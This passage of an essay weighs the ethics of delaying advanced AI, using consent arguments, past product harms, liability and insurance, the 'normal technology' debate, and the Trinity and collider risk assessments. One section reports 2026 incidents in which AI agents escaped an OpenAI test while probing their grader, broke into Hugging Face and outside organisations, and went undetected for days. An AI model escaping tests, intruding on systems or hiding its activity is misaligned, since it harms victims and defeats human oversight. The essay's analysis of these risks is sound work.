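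In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay on Bostrom's paper, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. His earlier paper had concluded that medical informed consent is a poor fit for projects that affect everyone, since a single refusal could stop any of them. He says majority agreement would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Even then, the majority couldn't give the kind of permission a surgical patient gives, because it would also be accepting the risk for those who voted no.

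People who die during a pause haven't consented to it either. Their deaths still differ morally from deaths caused by AI if killing someone is worse than failing to rescue them. A developer whose AI kills everyone has caused their deaths, while a government that delays a cure has left an existing disease in place. Many people accept this distinction, and it fits the surgical analogy, since a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even to save the patient's life. But a terminally ill person could reasonably reply that a government that forbids others to develop the cure is doing more than failing to help.

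Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people impose risks of death on others all the time, by driving to work or passing on the flu. A rule against ever doing so would forbid ordinary life, so he concludes that the argument must be about the size of the risks. This is a good reply to an absolute ban on imposing risk, but it doesn't remove the need for consent when the risk is much larger. Drivers also follow rules that the public has had some chance to shape.

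### What people want besides a longer life

Häggström also objects that people care about more than how long and how well they live. He expects that the average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't name 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is his guess at what a survey would find. Overriding such preferences for people's own good would be paternalistic, and Häggström rejects paternalism that risks everyone's life.

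Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their families roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This leaves out concern for people not yet born, as well as wishes unrelated to anyone's lifespan, such as wanting humanity to continue or wanting to live in a world one understands.

Häggström calls Bostrom's focus on existing people a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can answer any objection by saying he was only exploring one moral view. In the online discussion, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse this view on its own but that it might be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. Critics pointed to long-term plans for nuclear waste and climate change. These plans show that governments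 give future people some weight, though much less than an impersonal view would require.

Another critic in that discussion noticed that Bostrom's model gives the same value to two different choices. One is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. The other is to kill 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live that long. Most people would find the second choice monstrous, yet it leaves someone to carry on humanity. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that the second choice creates a terrible inequality between the dead and the survivors. His reply leaves his calculation intact, but it also means that people can't decide whether to launch based on life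 expectancy alone.

An impersonal view has its own dangers. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. On their view, replacing humans might be no loss if the AIs were happy enough. Suppose half of the AI disasters in the example led to such a future. A planner who counted that future as a success would treat the initial 20% risk as 10% and wait about 14 years instead of 17. That is still a long delay, but the more confident the planner was that the AIs would be happy, the less human extinction would count as a reason to wait.

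The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* urges effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, to have an answer to Hendrycks. Some readers objected that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a moral theory, since slave owners would have disliked what impartial ethics implied about slavery. They are right, but that doesn't give a company's staff the right to act on the theory at everyone else's risk.

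### Deaths during a delay and the end of humanity

For the person who dies, death during a delay is as irreversible as death in an extinction. If AI would otherwise have given that person another 1,400 years, the loss is also as large. Anyone who counts only existing people can therefore compare the two directly. About 62 million people would die during a year's delay, and each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so a year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a point.

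Deaths during a delay are permanent, but the survivors can still change the policy. After a year's delay, more than 8 billion people are still alive, and they can end the pause if safety work stalls or the promised cures begin to look more certain. After extinction, nobody can change course. The deaths during a delay are therefore a bounded harm to society, although the total grows every year, and the harm would no longer be bounded if nobody could end the pause.

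People will die during any delay, whereas extinction from AI may never happen, and this difference in certainty counts against delay. But a cure for ageing is uncertain too. If a safe superintelligence had only a 50% chance of curing ageing soon after launch, a year's delay would cause half as many expected deaths as it would if the cure were certain, and lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points would be enough to justify it.

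Extinction also prevents every later birth. A reader replying to Decker distinguished this from a policy that only changes which people are born. Under such a policy, other people are born instead, and their lives may be just as good. Survivors of a delay can have children too, but those children don't replace the people the bereaved have lost, and on a person-affecting view their births don't make up for the deaths at all.

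## Why past product cases are limited guides to AI

People often look to earlier products to judge whether anyone could correct a dangerous AI. Leaded petrol, asbestos, the painkiller Vioxx and CFC refrigerants all did serious harm. But almost everyone survived each mistake and could learn from it, and governments or manufacturers eventually acted.

### Four products compared

Workers who made the lead additive for petrol died of poisoning in 1924, and the next year doctors warned that exhaust fumes could harm the public. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road cars in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to do so. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the end of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

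British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain didn't ban the last type until 1999. The cancers it causes usually appear decades after exposure. The World Health Organization estimates that asbestos kills more than 200,000 people a year.

The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found several times as many heart attacks among its users as among people taking an older painkiller, and Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial. David Graham of the US drug regulator and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

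Two chemists warned in 1974 that gases called CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit these gases 13 years later, and the ozone layer is still recovering.

The table compares these products with an existential catastrophe from AI on the six assumptions behind the calculation for the invented drug:

| Assumption | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | Vioxx | CFCs | AI catastrophe |
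|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is bounded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful without controls | No |
| Individual risks are largely independent | Partly, since whole cities breathed it | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| The harm shows itself in use | Yes, but it was hard to trace | Yes, decades late | Yes, in trials | Yes, after theory had predicted it | Perhaps, in smaller incidents |
| People can withdraw the product | Yes | Yes, but old buildings still contain it | Yes | Yes, but the gas lingers | Only before the catastrophe |
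| Someone can compensate victims | In theory | Partly, though many makers went bankrupt | Yes, and Merck paid $4.85 billion | Hardly | No |
| Someone survives to correct the error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, or only people without the power to |

Vioxx is the case most like the invented drug, but it is also the least like AI. Researchers found the problem by comparing its users with people who took something else, which is impossible when a technology affects everyone at once. Lead is closer to that situation because almost everybody had some in their blood. Doctors took the usual level to be normal until the geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that it was about 100 times the natural level. Gradual disempowerment could be hard to recognise for a similar reason.

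### How close CFCs came to an unbounded harm

CFCs stay in the air for decades and damage the ozone layer everyone lives under, so nobody could have escaped the harm by refusing to buy a refrigerator. In 1974, before anyone had measured any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight high in the atmosphere would break CFCs apart and release chlorine, and that one chlorine atom could destroy thousands of ozone molecules. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the gases.

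*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without controls on ozone-destroying gases, in which their production grew by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled across the northern midlatitudes.

In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero by 2058. This shows the risk of waiting for signs of trouble before reacting, because someone monitoring only that region would have seen decades of reassuring data before the collapse.

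All-geo's *It's official* points out that the model omits the effect of CFCs, which are also greenhouse gases, on sea surface temperature. No one has shown that losing two-thirds of the ozone layer would have ended humanity, but it would have been a catastrophe for everyone at once, and it would have continued for decades after CFC production stopped.

Even the successful correction of ozone depletion is slow. Live Science's *Climate Success Story* reported Newman's projection that ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2032. In 2022, a UN assessment put the date at about 2040 for most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, 92 years after the first warning. The treaty's success wasn't assured either. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected it to work so well.

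Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, described a worse possibility in his 1995 Nobel lecture. Chemical companies might have used bromine instead of chlorine, and an atom of bromine destroys far more ozone. Crutzen thought a catastrophic ozone hole would then have opened everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Companies hadn't chosen chlorine with the ozone layer in mind, so it was partly luck that people had time to notice the danger and respond.

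### Early warnings and presumed safety

Each of these products drew a credible warning years before anyone stopped its use. The main obstacle to acting on the warnings was a presumption that the products were safe. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's chief medical adviser, insisted for decades that officials should not restrict leaded petrol until critics had shown harm at ordinary levels of exposure. When a Vioxx trial produced alarming results, Merck supposed that the older painkiller used for comparison had protected the heart, which let the company keep treating Vioxx as harmless.

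A list of famous disasters makes warnings look more reliable than they are, because it includes only the warnings that came true. In a 2013 report from the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and found only four cases in which regulators had clearly acted against a harmless or negligible risk. Many of the rest were real dangers or were still unresolved. This finding is a reason to take early warnings seriously, but most of the cases concerned chemicals, medicines and other hazards that scientists could test directly.

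This lesson applies to AI more easily than the record of successful correction does. If nobody has shown that a system is dangerous, it matters a great deal whether anyone has had the time, access and means to check.

### What trial and error needs

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended learning from mistakes and objected to rules that forbid people to try anything until they can show it will do no harm. He argued that people discover many dangers only by trying things, and that the knowledge and wealth they gain help them cope with the next danger. In his view, a society that avoided every small risk would stay ignorant and poor, and so be less safe. He favoured preventing harm mainly where people could predict the danger and knew what to do about it.

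His defence depends on the errors being small. People become safer through trials when they accept small dangers and learn from them how to avoid larger ones. Exploding boilers on American steamboats killed passengers and crew in the nineteenth century, but other boats kept running and Congress could still pass safety laws, as it did in 1838 and 1852.

An AI system that could kill everyone doesn't meet this condition. Its developers can still learn from the mistakes of weaker systems, and forbidding that would lose some of the best evidence available. But nobody can use trial and error to find the level of capability at which a mistake would kill everyone, because finding it that way would require making that mistake.

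### Courts and insurers

Liability makes companies careful because they expect to pay for accidents afterwards, so it gives them no reason to guard against an accident that would leave no courts, claimants or company.

Insurance fails for related reasons. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives six criteria for an insurable risk, adapted from a 1982 list by Berliner. Two of them are that losses should be largely independent and that the largest possible loss should have a limit, and extinction meets neither. An insurer could safely sell extinction cover at any price because nobody would be left to make a claim, so buyers could not infer the risk from the premium.

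Liability can also fail for harms far less severe than extinction. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment in the 1980s often couldn't afford insurance, and sometimes couldn't get it at all, because court awards were unpredictable. Nearly all injury claims end in dismissal or settlement, so courts seldom establish what happened or set a precedent.

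Nuclear power shows how large a risk insurance can cover, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws lessons from it for AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators now carry private insurance and share larger losses among themselves, while the law caps what they owe. A cap works for a reactor accident because a government would still exist to deal with the rest of the damage.

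The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way to make developers pay in advance for a catastrophe that nobody could sue over. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he suggests that courts impose punitive damages, a payment on top of the victim's losses, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that might have become a catastrophe. In simplified form,

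extra payment = chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Suppose a careless practice has a 1% chance of causing an ordinary accident and a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, extinction is a loss of $82 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $82 million. Dividing that by the 1% chance of an ordinary accident gives an extra payment of $8.2 billion after such an accident. A large developer could pay that and would have a strong reason to change the practice.

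If the chance of extinction is 1 in 1 million, the payment rises to $8.2 trillion, which would bankrupt a company worth $1 trillion. For that company, any increase in the chance beyond about 1 in 8 million adds nothing to the penalty, so its incentive to reduce the risk stops growing while extinction is still fairly unlikely.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises further objections. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that reliably accompany an existential risk may be hard to find. The payment might also be too indirect to make developers more careful. A fine for near misses also gives developers a reason to hide them, and if the first serious failure is the catastrophe, no court will ever hear a case.

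This paper's preferred alternative is for government to act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium based on risk, so that they pay before anything goes wrong. However, the government would need to estimate the same unknown probability as the court.

A more modest use of liability may work better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that no commercial insurer can cover an existential risk, but argues that precautions against lesser catastrophes would also reduce existential risk, to the extent the two risks are correlated. For example, better containment of AI systems could prevent both an expensive break-in and something much worse.

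### What survivors can learn from having survived

Everyone who studies past disasters lives in a society that survived them. If 1,000 civilisations each adopted a new technology with a 1% chance of destroying its adopter, about 990 would survive. If the chance were 50%, about 500 would survive. In both cases, historians in every surviving civilisation would find that no technology had ever wiped out their own civilisation.

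Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this selection effect. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called it an "anthropic shadow" and warned that it can lead people to underestimate catastrophic risks. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas rejects the claim that it creates a bias. By ordinary reasoning, survival is evidence of low risk because it is more likely when the risk is low. Someone who initially thought the 1% and 50% risks equally likely would give the lower risk a probability of 66% after surviving once. Defenders of the anthropic shadow object that people could never have observed their own extinction, so observing survival shouldn't change their estimate of the risk.

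Even if Thomas is right, a good record is only limited reassurance. According to a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after *n* successes in a row, the chance of failure on the next trial is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). By this rule, after 100 technologies that didn't destroy humanity, the chance that the next one will is still about 1%.

That figure isn't an estimate for AI, because the rule treats all the technologies as alike. Vioxx could never have killed the billions of people who didn't take it, so humanity's survival of Vioxx is almost no evidence about the odds of surviving a technology that could cause extinction. The selection effect matters for technologies that might have caused extinction, but the larger problem with ordinary products as evidence is that they never posed that risk.

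### The case for AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more confident that ordinary correction will work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has performed well at less important work. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

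History also supports Narayanan and Kapoor on races between companies. Competition drove down safety in American clothing factories, meatpacking, mines, steamboats and early aviation. They observe that in each industry the race ended once regulation made companies pay for poor safety. They accept that social media has gone less well, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow. Existential risk is harder still, because no company could pay the full cost of extinction, which was also the problem with the deposits Tan proposed.

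Kapoor and Narayanan's main policy is resilience, which means acting beforehand so that a society can absorb a shock and keep functioning. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives the example of computer worms, which caused billions of dollars in damage. Defenders responded with faster repairs, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. The transition was painful, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

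Recovery from a worm requires a society that still works. Nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe, so resilience has to stop smaller failures from growing into one. Sebastian Benthall thinks people underrate that possibility. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) treats risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability and complains that the debate neglects vulnerability. For instance, AI needs energy and components, and humans could sabotage the supply. If such defences cut vulnerability by 90%, the risk would fall by 90% however dangerous the hazard. This is a good reason to study human resilience, but Benthall doesn't measure how resilient humans are.

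Some resilience measures could also backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful models widely available so that defenders can use them, but acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI risk partly because there is no useful reference class, a set of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency. The same objection prevents anyone from using past products to show that the risk is low. They can still consistently use history to explain how regulation ends a race, because that argument is about causes and doesn't require a frequency. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes a different step in their reasoning, arguing that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI will remain like past technologies. Brianna Rosen, an Oxford researcher interviewed in Cybernews' *We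 think we've seen tech revolutions before*, warns that comparisons with the Industrial Revolution create a false sense of security, given how fast and how widely AI is spreading.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that hundreds of agents were involved, trying to find out how the test graded them. According to DT Next's *Loss of control*, the agents roamed the internet unnoticed for days. Anthropic then reviewed its own systems and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations.

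Kapoor and Narayanan see support here for their view that danger grows continuously. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Known security methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and the public reaction was fierce. There has been at least some correction since. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI has decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns.

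Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. The second admission weakens their earlier argument that testing catches a bad system before it can do harm, since the harm at OpenAI came from a system being tested.

Others see the incidents as early versions of something worse. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, calls them a "real-world preview" of losing control. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He thinks the main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

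The delays also resemble those in the product cases. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, date the first escapes within OpenAI to May and the company's first partial account to the end of July. Singal writes that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. If so, detection depended on an outside victim that could complain.

The incidents fit both sides' views, because both would expect weak agents to misbehave in small and visible ways. But they count against the more extreme claims on each side. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that AI development could get out of control quietly in a laboratory, with no warning shots. That could still happen, but people have now had a warning. On the other side, people can no longer assume that developers will be the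 first to notice when their own systems escape.

These incidents are also a biased sample, since people know only about the ones somebody noticed. Anthropic reported its three break-ins after going back to look, and details of many other cases at OpenAI came out weeks later. An agent that hid its activity well would be missing from the list, so the clumsiness of the known agents is poor evidence about any unknown ones. Better evidence would be whether developers start catching escapes before outsiders do, and whether detection improves faster than concealment.

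### Evidence that may arrive too late

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that such evidence will settle the argument in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he expects basic disputes to continue until it is too late to change course. He also gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, but says the number isn't precise and reflects how many of these disputes remain open. Open disputes alone wouldn't justify 50% rather than 5%, but his argument about timing doesn't depend on the higher figure.

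Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the uncertainty is deep but are more hopeful that research can reduce it. They compare catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Those measurements could be made over the seven years between the first alarm and the possible impact. Irving thinks our actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome with AI. Nobody knows whether research will resolve the uncertainty about misalignment within that time.

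Both sides want governments to act before the experts agree. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that would help no matter which side is right, such as reporting AI failures, protecting whistleblowers and doing more research on risks. Irving wants to pause AI development now. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to avoid limits on freedom that rest on beliefs reasonable people can reject, and a pause based on Irving's estimate would be hard to defend by that standard. But if Irving is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's defences against the most dangerous systems would have to work the first time.

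## Earlier decisions that carried a suspected risk to all humanity

Scientists have made a few decisions in which they suspected that a single mistake could destroy humanity. They tested an atomic bomb, switched on particle colliders and twice stopped a line of biological research. Humanity survived, but that is weak evidence that the decisions were good. It matters more who decided, what they calculated and how much risk they were willing to accept.

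### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists working on the first atomic bomb asked whether its heat might start nuclear fusion in the air or the sea. If nitrogen nuclei fused and released enough energy to make their neighbours fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, two of the project's leaders, decided to continue because German scientists might be building a bomb, and tried to work out the risk as they went.

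Their colleagues became convinced that ignition couldn't happen. The best-known analysis is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first test, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. A fire could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Even with assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger, the loss was always larger, though the margin shrank as the temperature rose. To reach the most worrying temperature, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to more than 100 billion degrees. By their figures, that would have taken over a million kilograms of completely burned fuel, and the first bomb burned about one kilogram.

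Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still allowed for a distant possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and asked for further work.

The test, called Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets beforehand on whether it would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was under pressure not to postpone the test, because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin and needed to know whether the bomb worked. When the flash came, Harvard's president, James Conant, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

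### Three in a million

In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that either number came from a calculation. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he finds nothing in the 1946 report from which to derive a probability. He also asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the bomb, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

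Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so the figure may reflect the risk he would accept more than the actual danger. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed about 60 million people in six years, or 27,000 a day. Someone who counted only expected deaths among the living could therefore accept the risk for a bomb that ended the war one average day sooner. But Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any such chance. Germany surrendered two months before the test, which removed the benefit he had started from. Anyone who believed the risk was three in a million had good reason to reconsider then.

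In 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman objected to a US plan to explode an atomic bomb under water. He wrote to Bethe that, to an outsider, the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He worried mainly that the public would turn against science if it learned that the safety argument was flimsy.

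The argument turned out to be sound. In 1979, two physicists calculated that the oceans could ignite only if they held about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and were set off by a bomb roughly a billion times as powerful as the Trinity bomb.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders smash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, as the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start, members of the public asked whether it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A physicist who tried to reassure them brought up another possibility, a strangelet, which is a hypothetical clump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might absorb nearby nuclei and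 grow until it had converted the whole planet.

*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes a committee that met at Berkeley in January 1978 to discuss whether an accelerator there could create super-dense matter that would consume the Earth. After a day and a half, its members agreed unanimously that it could not. They left a one-page report, but when Kapusta later asked the laboratory for a copy, the director's office couldn't find one.

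Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, appointed four physicists to examine the new collider. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* called the scenarios "firmly excluded" and found no reason for delay. They argued partly from theory, for instance that a strangelet would probably have a positive charge and therefore repel other nuclei. The rest of their argument relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If collisions like RHIC's produced deadly strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist.

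This natural experiment differs from the artificial one in how fast the debris moves. In a collider, two beams meet head on and the debris can end up nearly at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, the debris keeps moving fast and may break up before it can grow. Arnon Dar and two colleagues, in a study for the European laboratory CERN, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions produced dangerous strangelets, stars would sweep some of them up and explode. From the observed number of exploding stars, Dar's team calculated that the chance of disaster at RHIC was below 1 in 500 million a year.

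That argument also has a gap. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) relays Kent's point that strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. If so, strangelets made in a laboratory could destroy the Earth, while almost none of those made in space would survive long enough to reach a star.

### How small is small enough?

Dar's team called its upper limit on the risk of catastrophe "safe and stringent". The limit was 1 in 50 million over RHIC's planned ten years. Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive, which gave up to 120 expected deaths, and argued that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The head of CERN's panel called the multiplication "absurd".

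The Brookhaven physicists had made a worse mistake in their first draft, which said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they removed the phrase and declined to say what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never went back to the government for approval on the basis of the revised report.

Kent looked for a standard in the rules for other hazards. Under British guidelines on radioactive waste, operators were supposed to keep reducing the risk of accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people until it was below one in a million a year. Killing 6 billion people is about a billion times worse than killing five, so a consistent limit for the end of the world would be around 10^−15 a year. Counting future generations, he put it at 10^−22. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", under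 which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10^−9 a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes.

These figures are all upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero. He also concedes that at 10^−15 the calculation becomes unclear, because the chance that RHIC's discoveries will one day save a great many lives might be as large.

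The American judge Richard Posner estimated the risk in dollars in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The Harvard Crimson reports that he used a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster over ten years, and Mises Daily, in a hostile review, gives his cost of human extinction as $600 trillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $60 million. The collider's scientific value, minus its construction and running costs, would have to exceed that amount.

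Both inputs are doubtful. Kapusta says that Posner cited Dar's team for a limit of 1 in 5 million a year, a hundred times weaker than their main result. The number matches their limit for a slower disaster, in which a strangelet takes up to a billion years to consume the planet. The $600 trillion works out at only $100,000 for each person then alive. The value of a statistical life (VSL) that the Crimson quotes for American workers is $7 million, and Posner chose not to multiply it by the world's population. The expected loss changes enormously with either choice:

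| Chance of disaster over ten years | Expected deaths | Loss at $600 trillion in total | Loss at $7 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion (Brookhaven's strongest limit) | 0.12 | $12,000 | $840,000 |
| 1 in 50 million (Dar's main limit) | 120 | $12 million | $840 million |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | 600 | $60 million | $4.2 billion |
| 1 in 500,000 (Dar's limit for a slow disaster) | 12,000 | $1.2 billion | $84 billion |
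| 1 in 100,000 (Brookhaven's weakest limit) | 60,000 | $6 billion | $420 billion |

A calculation that can give any result from $12,000 to $420 billion can't settle whether to run a collider. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) agrees with Posner that such risks deserve more attention but finds his cost-benefit method underdeveloped and inconsistently applied.

Posner's complaint about who decided is more persuasive. He thought the four reviewers had a strong interest in seeing the experiments go ahead, and he wanted a federal board that could forbid such projects. He also cited the physicist Francesco Calogero's proposal for two teams, one to assess the risk and one to try to prove the experiment dangerous. Kapusta answers that the reviewers had rarely worked together and that physicists enjoy attacking each other's results. Yet Dar's team pointed out the weakness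 in the Moon argument, and Kent, who had no part in the experiment, caught the "comfortable margin". Calogero wanted to make such checking routine.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

When experts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the figure holds only if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full chance as

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

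Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of error, so a better calculation within the same argument would barely change it.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. One estimate is that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954 released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Dar's argument about RHIC takes around 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is far higher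 than the risk it was meant to rule out.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument used our survival as evidence that the risk was low, but ignored the selection effect that people can only observe a history in which they survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed and calculated an upper limit below 10^−12 a year, so the collider still appeared safe.

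CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008, had a better safety case because it didn't depend on a single argument. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano reasoned as follows:

1. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes that the Earth stopped, with no ill effects.
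3. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40. Under the formula above, saying 10^−20 instead would have made no practical difference. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the safety case had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no basis for such confidence.

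There is no basis for a much higher figure either. A mistake in a proof of safety doesn't create a danger, and the LHC could destroy the Earth only if several separate pieces of physics were wrong in just the right way. The formula is a good reason to ignore the difference between 10^−20 and 10^−40 and to value independent arguments, but a weaker reason to think the LHC was unsafe.

### Two pauses in biology

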